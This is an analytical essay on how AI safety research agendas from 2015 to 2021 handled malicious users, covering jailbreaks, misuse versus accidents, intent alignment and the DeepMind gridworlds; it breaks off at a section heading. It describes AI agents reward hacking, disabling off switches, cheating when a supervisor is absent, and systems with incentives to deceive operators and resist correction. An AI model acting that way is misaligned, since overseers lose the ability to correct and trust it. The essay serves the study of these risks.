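# How AI safety research agendas before 2022 treated malicious users

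## What is a malicious user, and how does the problem differ from a misaligned objective?

An AI safety research agenda is a published list of problems that its authors want other researchers to work on, along with their reasons. University groups, non-profit institutes and AI companies published a series of them between about 2015 and 2021, hoping to learn how machine-learning systems might do harm before they became powerful enough to do serious harm. Most of the problems concern harm that nobody wants, such as when a designer gives a system a badly chosen goal or an operator uses it in conditions its training did not cover. Few concern a malicious user, meaning a person with ordinary access to a system who deliberately seeks harmful or forbidden behaviour from it.

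Developers now deal with malicious users every day. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users have written and traded jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to get a model to do what its developer trained or told it not to do. The older agendas' omission of malicious users matters only if these users pose a different problem from the ones the agendas covered. For the most part they do, because preventing bad goals and failures in unfamiliar surroundings would not also stop people who mean harm.

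### Who wants the harm

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), probably the best known of the agendas, gives the standard examples of unwanted harm. It defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of a system, and illustrates this with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. If the designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it can collect the reward by disabling its own vision. Such a robot has a misaligned objective, meaning a goal, set or learned in training, that differs from what the designer wanted. Better learning and more data do not fix this, since a more capable robot will only find this shortcut sooner.

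A distributional shift is a difference between the inputs a system learned from and those it receives in use. It can cause failures even when the system's goal is sound. A cleaning robot that learned on factory floors that harsh chemicals work well might use them in an office, or it might try to wash an office pet with soap the first time it encounters one. This is dangerous because the system often gives no sign that its training hasn't prepared it for the situation. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings will do badly on noisy ones and still assign high confidence to its mistakes.

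A person who wants to burn down the office might ask the cleaning robot to push a wet mop into an electrical outlet. The robot's objective may be exactly what its designers intended, which is to do the cleaning that people ask for, and the request may look much like thousands of earlier ones. This is misuse, meaning harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to cause, against the developer's wishes. Making the robot more obedient makes this problem worse.

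In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote that AI risks were by then usually divided into misuse and accidents. Someone worried about misuse tries to change the motives, incentives or access of the person who means harm, while someone worried about accidents wants engineers to be more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both approaches focus only on the last step in the causal chain. They cite the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The objection also applies to malicious users, because a company decided to release a model that would fulfil their harmful requests. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*,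 still group risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent.

A user's intent is not always clear. Many people provoke chatbots out of curiosity or for fun, and *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) treats these cases as a grey area between accident and attack. The term "misuse" is also used inconsistently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) applies it even to a patient who relies on wrong medical advice from a language model. Nobody in that case is hostile, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe would classify it as an accident.

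*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) gives a rough count of how often malice played a part in AI failures. Of the 92 incidents in a public database, 8 involved some degree of malicious intent, and in 2 of those the only possible malicious party was the AI itself. Humans were responsible for the other 6. In 3 of these, social media users or content creators manipulated a system into showing inappropriate content or producing hate speech, which is very close to what jailbreakers do now. These numbers are small, but they reflect the systems deployed by then, few of which took open-ended requests from strangers.

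### Attacks on a system, and abuse of a working one

A person who means harm can go about it in two ways, and computer specialists have long treated them separately. One is to attack the system. Protecting a system against that is the business of security, which Qi and colleagues contrast with safety: safety work tries to prevent harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security work tries to prevent harm that outsiders do to the system. In aviation, safety means standards for aircraft and procedures for flying them, and security means passenger screening and reinforced cockpit doors. (Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both, which has caused some trouble in nuclear diplomacy.)

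The other way is abuse, in which the system works as designed and someone uses it to hurt other people. *Hacking Security*, by Goerzen and Coleman, reports an August 2019 speech to security researchers in which Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, defined abuse as "the technically correct use of the products we build, to cause harm". Stamos drew a triangle, labelled its small tip "InfoSec" and its broad base "Abuse", and told the researchers that they had all dedicated their lives to the tip.

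Abuse is hard for security specialists to handle because their tools are built on the assumption that the attacker and the user are different people. Hutchings's *Technology facilitated abuse and the security paradox* examines intimate partner violence, where the abuser often owns the account, pays the bill and knows the password. A parent who tracks a child's walk to school and a man who tracks his partner's movements use the same feature, so engineers can't block the second use without breaking the first. The problem is even greater with text, because a convincing email from a bank and one from a fraudster posing as the bank can be identical.

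Attacks on machine-learning systems had already begun to make enemies harder to distinguish from users. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model makes a mistake, such as an X-ray with a little added noise that changes a "normal" reading to an "abnormal" one. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) covers eleven kinds of attack, including this one, and classifies each by whether the attacker breaks any technical rule of access. In seven of them, the attacker breaks none, needing no stolen password or special privileges and sending queries just as a legitimate customer would. One of the seven is close to a jailbreak. Researchers used specially crafted queries to make an image classifier count squares, a task its makers never gave it. The researchers then imagined a spammer using the same trick on a commercial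 photo service to solve the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

A jailbreak is an attack because the user defeats the part of the model that would have declined the request, which is a security failure. It is also abuse if the user then uses the output to harm someone else. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant as both a tool and a target for bad actors, and count bypassing its safety mechanisms as a malicious use in itself.

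A guardrail can fail without causing harm, and some of the disagreement over jailbreaks comes from that. Critics point out that the bomb-making instructions people extract from jailbroken chatbots are often naive and impractical, so nobody is less safe. Qi and colleagues answer that the guardrail is supposed to hold, and that it has failed if someone breaks it, however poor the instructions are. The critics have a point about harm in any given year, but the reply is persuasive because future models may be more capable while their guardrails are no stronger.

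### Averages and worst cases

To state the differences exactly, we write $L(f,x)$ for the probability that a model $f$ fails on an input $x$, meaning that it does something the designer did not want. Amodei and colleagues write $p_0$ for the training distribution of inputs and $p^*$ for the distribution in use.

The failure rate in ordinary use, when the world resembles the training data, is an average over the training inputs: $R_{\text{ordinary}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_0}[L(f,x)]$. Under a distributional shift, it is an average over different inputs: $R_{\text{shift}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p^*}[L(f,x)]$. The new inputs may be much harder, but they do not depend on $f$; noise on a phone line, for example, does not get worse specifically on the inputs that a speech recogniser handles badly.

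A malicious user looks at how the model responds and picks the worst input available: $R_{\text{malicious}} = \max_{x \in X} L(f,x)$, where $X$ is everything the user is able to type. This does depend on $f$. If the developer repairs the model at one point, the user goes looking for another. (No real user finds the true maximum, so the formula gives a ceiling. How near people get to it depends on how many tries they have.)

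A misaligned objective arises in training, which can only reduce a quantity the developer can measure, $L'$. The objective is misaligned when $L'$ differs from $L$. The robot with its vision disabled scores perfectly on $L'$, "no mess seen", but fails on $L$ in the same office where it trained. It fails even though nothing is wrong with its inputs, and no adversary has to search for a weakness.

An average can never exceed the maximum, so a developer who could push the worst case down to nearly zero would also have dealt with ordinary use and with every shift inside $X$. But a low average puts no limit on the worst case, as methods for handling shift illustrate. One method that Amodei and colleagues describe estimates performance on new inputs by giving each training example the weight $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, so that examples typical of the new setting count for more. It assumes that the right answer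 for a given input has not changed, and its estimates are too noisy to be useful unless the two distributions are close. A jailbreak may be a string of text that no ordinary user would ever write. Its probability under $p_0$ is then practically zero, so the training data contain no such examples to re-weight.

The engineering goals therefore differ. As Qi and colleagues describe it, companies train chatbots to decline bad requests by collecting many examples through red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model misbehave, and then reducing the average failure rate over that fixed collection. Security researchers aim for $\min_f \max_x L(f,x)$, the model whose worst case is least bad, and one successful attack is usually enough to discredit a defence. Qi and colleagues warn against applying that standard to accidents. A defence that a determined attacker can bypass may still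 help a lot against ordinary noise, and training a chatbot to decline bad requests may still protect many innocent users from offensive replies even if the chatbot can be jailbroken.

If a text assistant fails once in 10,000 ordinary queries, and 10,000 people each send it one query, the chance of at least one failure is $1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000}$, or about 63%, assuming failures are independent. A busy service will therefore have regular accidents even if no user is malicious. But if someone posts a prompt online that makes the assistant fail 80% of the time, and 1,000 people try it once each, they will cause about 800 failures, compared with an expected 0.1 from 1,000 ordinary queries.

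The model and its failure rate on ordinary queries are the same as they were the day before. If those 1,000 attempts sit among a million queries, the assistant fails about 900 times, a rate of 0.09%, and the developer can truthfully report that it behaves well more than 99.9% of the time. That average leaves out two other facts. Finding the prompt may have taken its inventor weeks, but everyone else only has to copy it. And an accidental failure usually reaches someone who did not ask for it and may well discard it, whereas the 800 deliberately induced failures went to people who wanted them.

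### A prohibition has to exist first

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines misuse enablement as the deliberate circumvention of technical restrictions that a system's owner has put on its use. An attack therefore fits this definition only if the owner has set a restriction, but it doesn't matter what the restriction forbids. Examples include a system prompt, meaning standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the conversation, and training on human feedback that teaches the model to decline certain requests. A jailbreak needs only query access, the ability to send the model text and read its answer.

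The same taxonomy lists misuse enablement only for systems that generate content. For systems that merely predict or classify, it lists only attacks on availability, integrity and privacy. That seems right. An image classifier labels any picture it gets, so people can fool it, but it has no refusals for them to overcome. A language model that has only learned to continue text is similar. Given the opening of a hateful pamphlet, it will probably write the rest, and the user has committed abuse without having to attack anything. A developer who objects to this does so through the terms of service or through access control, which limits who may use the model and for what.

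Refusals like those of today's chatbots hardly existed when researchers wrote the first safety agendas, so the absence of jailbreaks from those agendas proves little. But people can want a system to do harm whether or not it refuses requests, so a reader can fairly expect the early agendas to have considered malicious users.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues pointed to advances in computer vision, video games, self-driving cars and the board game Go. They thought that systems that only give recommendations to a human, such as speech systems, usually had limited potential for harm. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued a given text in passable English. GPT-3, released in 2020 to customers OpenAI had approved, could attempt many tasks described in plain words. ChatGPT, which had been trained to decline some requests, opened to anyone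 with an account on 30 November 2022, more than six years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and about a year after the last agendas of the period.

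## Where did the first problem lists, from 2015 to 2017, put the malicious user?

The early problem lists mention people who intend harm, but mostly as intruders, spammers, terrorists with autonomous weapons, and criminals who train their own systems. The lists almost never mention a user who has an account and gives the system an order intending harm, and some of the remedies they propose would make that user more dangerous.

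### Intruders

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) sets out the kind of research called for in an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. Alongside economics, law and ethics, it lists four areas of computer science. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, and validity means making sure that those requirements are the right ones. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible can meet that requirement by repeatedly dumping its dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. Control means that people can still correct the system once it is running. Security means preventing "intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties".

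The word "unauthorized" excludes the customer who logs in with their own password. Russell and colleagues give examples that fit the definition. They mention Heartbleed and Bash, two then-recent flaws in widely used software, and suggest using machine learning to detect intrusions, analyse malware and find exploitable mistakes in code. They also expect attackers to use AI in cyberattacks. They come closest to asking whom a system should obey when they say that networked AI systems will have to manage their trust, but part of the work they cite for this is about wireless sensor networks.

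The validity examples on this list, like the vacuum cleaner, are about well-meaning designers who asked for the wrong thing, but validity could have covered the malicious user too. Russell and colleagues write a verification theorem in the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions $\phi$, then the behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$". A verified system can still do harm if $\phi$ is false in the real world, or if $\psi$ is a bad requirement. A malicious user could exploit either flaw without breaking in or finding a bug. If $\phi$ includes the assumption that whoever gives the orders means well, one malicious user makes it false, and the proof then guarantees nothing. If $\psi$ is simply that the system carries out its user's orders, the proof holds, and the system reliably does the harm that user orders.

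For the long term, Russell and colleagues widen the range of attackers to include the AI system itself. They propose research on "containers" for systems that might misbehave and defenses against attacks from within. They discuss people who want to use AI to hurt others under law and ethics, where they ask whether autonomous weapons would become the preferred tool of oppressors or terrorists. This is a policy question, and the computer science sections don't address it.

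### Systems that deceive their operators

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, was worried about a different adversary. *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced MIRI's first agenda that December, with six supporting papers on subjects such as decision theory and the learning of values. In the agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask how people can build a machine smarter than any human that reliably pursues the goals they give it, how they can specify goals that are actually beneficial, and how they can make sure that the machine helps its programmers to correct their mistakes.

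Soares and Fallenstein argue that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a very capable system would by default have an incentive to deceive its operators and resist changes to its design. This makes the operators potential victims. In their discussion of decision theory, Soares and Fallenstein describe games in which all the players are programs that can read each other's source code. Some of these programs manage to cooperate while remaining impossible to exploit.

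Part of the reason may be how they chose their problems. They wanted problems that were tractable, neglected, specifically relevant to alignment, and unsafe to delegate to an AI system. They left out program verification, which they call absolutely crucial, mainly because it already had an active research community. The same criterion would have excluded computer security, though they don't say so.

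A better defence of the omission is that building an aligned system would also deal with malicious users. Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Burning down an office is not a beneficial goal, so an aligned system would refuse to help an arsonist. Someone who expects the future to depend on one superintelligent machine with the right goals therefore has little reason to worry about who uses it.

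That defence doesn't work as well for MIRI's second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016). MIRI promised about half of its research time to this agenda (*New paper*, 2016). Taylor and colleagues ask how to keep learning systems aligned with "the interests of the operators", which would include doing harm if the operators were malicious. They surely didn't intend this, and they write that systems should follow their operators' intentions without posing risks to society at large. But none of their eight topics is about operators who intend harm. Under the eighth, MIRI planned to look for ways to stop systems from treating their operators as adversaries.

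One objective that Taylor and colleagues consider is to do what a trusted human would have done, given some time to think. If the system gets this right, they argue, the outcome is no worse than if the trusted human had possessed the system's capabilities. That guarantee doesn't rule out serious harm if the human is malicious. When discussing systems that infer goals by watching humans, they note that humans are often "irrational, ill-informed, incompetent, and immoral", but they treat this as a difficulty in learning from demonstrations, because the system may draw the wrong conclusions about what people value.

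Taylor and colleagues (2016) discuss human enemies under their first topic, data that fit more than one interpretation. They retell an old story about a US army neural network that seemed to distinguish Soviet from American tanks but was actually distinguishing sunny photographs from cloudy ones. They then suppose that the Soviets hear about the classifier and start disguising their tanks, much as spammers already rewrite their messages to get past filters. The inputs now depend on the system, so statistical guarantees that assume they don't no longer hold. Taylor and colleagues saw that this dependence makes an adversary worse than an ordinary distributional shift.

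But the user of the classifier is the American who wants to know whose tank it is, not the Soviet tank commander. The remedy that Taylor and colleagues favour depends on the user's honesty. They describe a learner that keeps every hypothesis consistent with its data, answers only when all of them agree, and otherwise asks a human. This is a good way to find out what a well-meaning person wants, but a malicious person will just confirm the request.

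### Two lines about crime

Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016. The paper is about accidents, which it defines on its first page as unintended, so misuse falls outside its subject. It also notes that public discussion often calls the reduction of accident risk "AI safety". Under that usage, misuse belongs to a different field and is not a neglected part of AI safety.

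"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where in the process things went wrong. The designer may have chosen the wrong objective, which leads to negative side effects (a robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route) and reward hacking (it finds a way to score well without doing the job). The designer may have the right objective but be unable to check it often enough (scalable oversight). Or the objective may be fine but the system goes wrong in learning, either because it tries something dangerous to see what happens (safe exploration) or because its training data don't resemble the world it works in. All three origins lie in the making of the system, and there is no category for harm that someone else intends when the designers have done their work well.

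Security and abuse each get one line near the end, in a list of related research that also covers privacy, fairness, transparency and policy. The security question is what a malicious adversary can do to a machine-learning system, with six works cited. The abuse question is how to prevent people from using such systems to attack or harm others, with one work cited, an open letter about autonomous weapons. According to a footnote, security concerns attacks on a legitimate system, as when a criminal tries to fool a face recogniser, while abuse concerns attacks by a system that an adversary controls, as when a criminal trains a "smart hacker" program to break into a website.

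The two examples leave out jailbreaking, in which a company runs the system and an outsider gives it instructions. A jailbreaker fools someone else's system, like the criminal at the face recogniser, but does so to put it to work, like the criminal with the hacking program. That second criminal trained the program, so no developer could refuse. It would be unfair to make too much of this omission, since the examples come from a footnote, and Amodei and colleagues call research on these neighbouring topics urgent and promising.

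"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) said that systems which only make recommendations could do little harm, a view DeepMind researchers disputed in 2021. This made malicious users of such systems look unimportant. The paper treats a language model's offensive text as a mistake under distributional shift, like a classifier's overconfident wrong medical diagnosis, although Twitter users had deliberately goaded Microsoft's chatbot Tay into offensive posts three months earlier. The model in the paper's example fails to detect that its text is offensive. A user who asks for offensive text already knows that it is, and better calibration of the model's confidence won't change what that user wants.

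### An arsonist with a cleaning robot

The five problems may cover malicious users under other names. One way to check is to ask of each problem whether it covers a person who wants to burn down the office and asks the cleaning robot to push a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

The mop and the outlet come from the discussion of safe exploration, where the robot tries different ways of mopping without knowing which are dangerous. One remedy is to hard-code a ban, as engineers do when they program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. A ban on putting wet mops in outlets works no matter who gives the order. But Amodei and colleagues warn that designers can't list every catastrophe in advance, and a malicious user will look for the ones they left out. Another remedy is for the robot to check risky actions with a human first. This fails if the human it asks is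 the arsonist, who will approve the action.

Methods for handling distributional shift help only if the request looks unfamiliar, and the arsonist can word it like any other cleaning job. If the robot does notice something odd, Amodei and colleagues describe asking humans for information as one natural response, but the human it asks may be the arsonist.

Of these problems, scalable oversight is the least suited to dealing with a malicious user, because its objective is how happy the user would be with the robot's work after a few hours of looking at the result in detail. Researchers can't spend hours on inspection for every training example, so they look for quicker signals that predict the same verdict. A user who wanted an office burned down would be happy after inspecting the ashes, so the better this research succeeds, the more reliably the robot would commit arson for such a user.

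It is harder to say whether reward hacking covers misuse. The robot does what the user asked and is rewarded for it, so it isn't exploiting a loophole. But someone could argue that the designers wanted it to do what users ask unless that is harmful, and wrote down only the first half. On this view, every harmful request that a system fulfils shows a misspecified objective, and *Concrete Problems* covered misuse after all. That argument is correct but limited, because somebody still has to decide which requests to refuse, and then find the wordings that get around the refusal. One remedy on the list resembles that work. Amodei and colleagues suggest turning the reward function into an agent that searches for situations that the system rates highly and a human rates low. They meant it to catch a system that games its own score, but the same search applied to users' requests would be a kind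 of automated red teaming.

The discussion of side effects has the most to offer. One proposal there compares the state of the office after the robot has acted with the state it would have been in had the robot stayed passive. In a simple version the robot maximises

$$R - \lambda\, d(s, s_{\text{null}}),$$

where $R$ is the reward for the task, $s$ and $s_{\text{null}}$ are the two states, $d$ measures how much they differ, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the difference counts. A fire changes nearly everything in the office, so with a large enough $\lambda$ the robot leaves the outlet alone, and it doesn't need to guess at anyone's intentions.

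The penalty depends on how much the robot changes, regardless of who suffers from it. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for obeying, and $\lambda$ is 1. Starting a fire that changes 1,000 things in the office would score −990, so the robot won't do it. Handing the user a slip of paper with a colleague's password on it changes one thing and scores 9, so the robot does it. Amodei and colleagues found a similar weakness in a measure of how much influence an agent has over its surroundings, which counts a button that cuts off the electricity to a million homes as a single bit.

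*Concrete Problems* also describes the penalty as a substitute for the ideal, a system that understands everyone its actions affect and avoids harming their interests. Such a system would protect the office workers from the arsonist, and this is the closest that *Concrete Problems* comes to the malicious user. But the method it cites as a step towards this ideal, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, has one robot working with one human to achieve that human's goals, so the user's wishes can't conflict with anyone else's. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes a related criticism of both *Concrete Problems* and MIRI's first agenda, that neither directly addresses AI systems that serve more than one stakeholder.

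### A foe that hides the reward

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from DeepMind, lists robustness to adversaries as one of eight safety problems. It presents the problems as nine small computer games so that researchers can measure progress on them. Each game takes place on a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells, where an agent moves one cell at a time and learns by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error in pursuit of numerical reward. The agent sees its reward, $R$, but never sees a second score, $R^*$, which measures what the researchers actually wanted.

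$R$ and $R^*$ differ in five of the games, and Leike and colleagues call the problems in these games specification problems. In these games, the agent can disable its own off switch, push a box into a corner from which the box can't be moved, take a forbidden short cut while its supervisor is away, put a bucket over its head so that all its tomato plants look watered, or exploit a loophole in the scoring of a boat race. The boat race gives the agent 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, so it can score by moving back and forth over one arrow instead of going round the track. $R$ is then high, while $R^*$, which measures progress round the track, stays near zero.

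In the other four games, which pose robustness problems, $R$ and $R^*$ are identical, but something makes the points harder to get. One game has a flask of whisky that makes the agent move mostly at random, another has a lake of lava whose edge shifts between training and testing, a third has water that the agent should avoid even while it is still learning, and the fourth, called friend or foe, has an adversary.

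Friend or foe has three rooms, each with two boxes, one of which holds a reward. In the white room, the reward is in a random box. In the green room, a "friend" program predicts the agent's next choice from its past ones and puts the reward in that box. In the red room, a "foe" program makes the same kind of prediction but puts the reward in the box the agent is less likely to open. If the agent opens the left-hand box with probability $p$, and the program has learned $p$, the agent's chance of a reward is $\max(p, 1-p)$ with the friend and $\min(p, 1-p)$ with the foe. The agent should therefore always open the same box with the friend. Against the foe, its best chance is one half, which it gets only by opening each box with equal probability.

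Leike and colleagues trained two recent algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. They used 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, because A2C tends to be unstable. Both algorithms did well in the friend's room. Rainbow makes some random moves during training to explore, and in the foe's room it learned to walk up against a wall and keep bumping into it until a random move sent it left or right. This worked while random moves were common, but by the end they made up only 1% of its moves. If they were spread evenly over the four directions, a sideways one came about once in 200 steps, so Rainbow had roughly a 39% chance of getting one within an episode's 100-step limit. A2C learned to choose at random and came close to the best possible result in all three rooms.

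The question behind the game was how an agent can detect friendly and hostile intentions and adapt to them, which is broad enough to include a malicious user. But Leike and colleagues trained the agent separately in each room to make evaluation easier, so it never had to work out which kind of program it was dealing with.

The foe also differs from a malicious user in its relationship to the agent. It gives no orders and tries to make the agent fail, whereas a malicious user gives the orders and hopes the agent will succeed, which harms someone else. In terms of the two scores, a malicious user would choose an $R$ whose pursuit makes $R^*$ very low, because harm to other people counts against $R^*$. This would be a specification problem with an adversary, and none of the nine games has that structure.

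Leike and colleagues' reasoning would place the malicious user among the specification problems, the harder half of their list. They point out that an agent collects more reward as it becomes more robust, so it has an incentive to overcome robustness problems. An agent in the red room, for example, gains reward by outwitting the foe. But an agent has no incentive to correct a faulty reward function, so they suggest that specification problems should have priority. An agent that serves a malicious user gains reward by obeying, so it has no incentive to resist.

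### The games again, with language models

In June 2026, Çağatan and Zhao reran the games with language models as the players in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. The models received the grid as text and chose among four moves, but the prompt didn't explain the goal or the scoring. Even without training on the games, the models often did better on the visible score than on the hidden one. In the game with the absent supervisor, GPT-5-mini averaged 28 on the visible score and 13 on the hidden one. In the boat race, it kept moving back and forth over a single arrow, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and reached a hidden score of 48.

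The models that did badly may have misunderstood the task. Çağatan and Zhao tested this by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still less than half of Qwen3-235B-Thinking's score with no instructions. Misunderstanding could also make a model look safe. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well in the off-switch game because it mistook the shutdown tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

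Reinforcement learning made things worse. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the games. In the boat race, the two largest ended with a visible score of about 22 and a hidden score of about 0. Three changes, each tested on some of the games, didn't solve the problem: prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves, and finer-grained credit for individual steps. This is good evidence that the specification half of the 2017 list still matters for language models.

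It provides much less evidence about adversaries. In friend or foe, the four untrained models averaged between 22 and 38 points out of a maximum of roughly 40, but those averages cover all the rooms, with no separate figure for the foe's. A model that always opened the same box could do very well with the friend and badly with the foe, and still have a respectable average. Çağatan and Zhao also left the game out of their training experiments.

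Another recent adaptation, *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), drops it and turns five of the gridworlds into office work, in which an agent migrates a database, deploys software, reviews compliance, handles support tickets or uses a coding plugin. Support tickets come from strangers, so that task could easily have included a malicious user, but the danger built into it is that the agent will game its figures for resolved tickets.

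## Whom did alignment agendas from 2018 to early 2021 assume the user to be?

Researchers who wrote alignment agendas in these years mostly treated the user as the principal, the person whose wishes an AI system is supposed to serve. They asked how a system could find out what its user wants and then try to do it. That problem is the same when the user has bad aims, because the system still has to find out what the user wants and succeeds if the user gets it. Some of these researchers saw this and openly set the issue of bad aims aside. Others searched for inputs that make a system fail badly, as a malicious user does, but they were looking for different failures.

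### Trying to do what the operator wants

Paul Christiano, who had helped develop methods for training AI systems on human feedback, proposed a deliberately narrow definition of alignment in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (April 2018). He calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This property is usually called intent alignment.

The definition covers what the system is trying to do, not how well it does it. If A thinks that H likes apples and so buys some, A is aligned even if H prefers oranges. An aligned system can still misunderstand an instruction, miss a side effect or make a moral error. It should also try to learn what H wants, which includes judging whether a question is important enough to interrupt H.

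Christiano wanted to separate getting an AI system to try to do the right thing from working out which thing is right. He argued in the essay that broader definitions of alignment include problems that are much less urgent and probably need different techniques. In the discussion that followed, he withdrew that remark, saying that a definition shouldn't be used to rank research problems and that alignment was not obviously a higher priority than other parts of safety.

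If H wants to cheat pensioners by charging them for roof repairs they don't need, an intent-aligned assistant drafts the letters. It may ask whether H would rather have many small payments or a few large ones, just as it might ask whether H prefers apples or oranges. It might write to a retired police officer by mistake because it doesn't know enough, but a more capable assistant would leave the officer off the list. Every improvement that Christiano describes, whether in understanding H's preferences or in knowing about the world, therefore makes the fraud more effective.

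The pensioners' losses matter to this assistant only as much as they matter to H. Say that one letter brings H 500 pounds and costs the victim 2,000, and that H gives the victim's losses a weight $w$ relative to H's own gains. To H, the letter is worth

$$500 - 2000w,$$

which is positive whenever $w$ is below 0.25. A fraudster's $w$ is close to zero. An assistant that understands its operator perfectly will know this and send the letter.

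Christiano wrote "operator", not "user", so H could be the company that runs the assistant. The fraudster would then be someone typing into it, and an assistant that refuses him may be doing exactly what H wants. The definition allows this reading, but the reading doesn't resolve the difficulty if the company is dishonest, and the essay never mentions an H with bad aims.

Christiano was still using the definition in December 2021, when he described intent alignment on the podcast AXRP as the property that "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do". His stereotypical example of failure was a system that wants paperclips when humanity wants human flourishing, so the "you" of the definition became humanity in the example. Treating humanity as the principal removes the malicious user from the problem, because humanity as a whole has no wish to defraud itself, while a single customer might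 want to defraud others.

### The user as teacher

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) define the alignment problem as how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. In their approach, the user gives feedback on what the agent does, and a reward model learns from this feedback to predict what the user would approve of. The agent then learns by trial and error to score well with the reward model.

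This approach assumes that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. When judging is too hard for the user, Leike and colleagues propose training other agents in the same way to help. Both assumptions hold quite well for a fraudster. Judging a scam letter by the money it brings in is easier than writing one, and helper agents could compare a thousand drafts.

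Leike and colleagues confine themselves to "aligning a single agent to a single user". They leave out three questions that they call obviously important: whose preferences an agent should follow, how to trade off the preferences of different users, and when the agent should disobey, which is the question of refusal.

That restriction also changes what counts as a safety problem. They hope that a good reward model will deal with all design specification problems, such as agents that cause needless side effects or cheat when nobody is watching. They derive these problems from an intuitive understanding of what the user would not want, so an agent that empties a pensioner's bank account has caused a side effect in this sense only if the user minds.

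The method favors the user less than this suggests. In the set-up Leike and colleagues describe, the person who gives the feedback is also the person the agent serves. But a company could have its own staff give the feedback and then release the finished agent to strangers. The reward model would then reflect the staff's intentions, and it could give an agent a lower score for helping a fraudster. Nothing in the approach rules this out, since Leike and colleagues say it works with any user's preferences and any ethical outlook, given enough feedback.

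### One human and one machine

David Krueger, the second author of that agenda, returned to the omitted questions in June 2020 in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, written with Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley. ARCHES examines 29 research directions for their value in preventing human extinction. It describes the use of AI as delegation and sorts it by how many humans and how many AI systems take part. In single/single delegation, one human hands a task to one system. In multi/single delegation, several humans share a system. The other two types, single/multi and multi/multi, involve several systems. An institution can count as one human if it is united enough.

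Critch and Krueger observe that technical work on catastrophic risks from AI had focused primarily on the single/single case. They find this understandable, since making a system do what even one person wants is already hard. But they expect the case to become more complicated, because the makers of a powerful system will want to sell copies, rival groups will want to imitate it, and outsiders will want a share in controlling it.

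Counting participants does not by itself identify malicious users. When an assistant obeys a fraudster, single/single delegation has fully succeeded. The pensioner being defrauded has delegated nothing and so isn't counted. In this scheme, the fraud becomes a technical problem only if someone else, such as the developer or the public, also has a say in what the assistant does, which makes it multi/single delegation by people who disagree.

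Deliberate harm does come up in Critch and Krueger's risk scenarios, which concern AI technology that would transform the Earth in ways that humans could neither stop nor survive. They sort the ways such technology might be deployed by what its developers knew and intended. In the first three cases, no single team is responsible, the developers fail to see how powerful the technology is, or they fail to see that it is misaligned. In the other two, the developers know about the danger, and either someone deploys the technology against their wishes or they deploy it themselves.

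If the system is deployed against its developers' wishes, hackers may have stolen the code, or a military or terrorist group may have taken it by force. If the developers deploy it voluntarily, they may be indifferent to human survival or confused by bad moral arguments, or they may be a military or terrorist organisation that hopes to threaten its enemies. So the people who mean harm in these scenarios either build the system or steal it, much like the intruders and criminals in the earlier problem lists.

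One of Critch and Krueger's scenarios comes closer to describing the ordinary user. Developers release a system without adequate controls on how others interact with it afterwards, and those interactions turn it into something catastrophic. They don't say who is interacting with the system or why. To address this group of risks, they propose helping well-meaning developers recognise and prevent harmful uses of their inventions, which would also be a good description of misuse research.

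They leave out the scenario in which an ordinary user could probably do the most damage. Under the heading "hazardous deliverables", they note that advanced AI could help people develop dangerous technologies, and they give nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as past examples. An AI system could cause this kind of catastrophe just by being good at helping, even if it had no goal of its own. Their technical directions don't explicitly address this, though they think similar principles of oversight could.

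### A paper about chatbots

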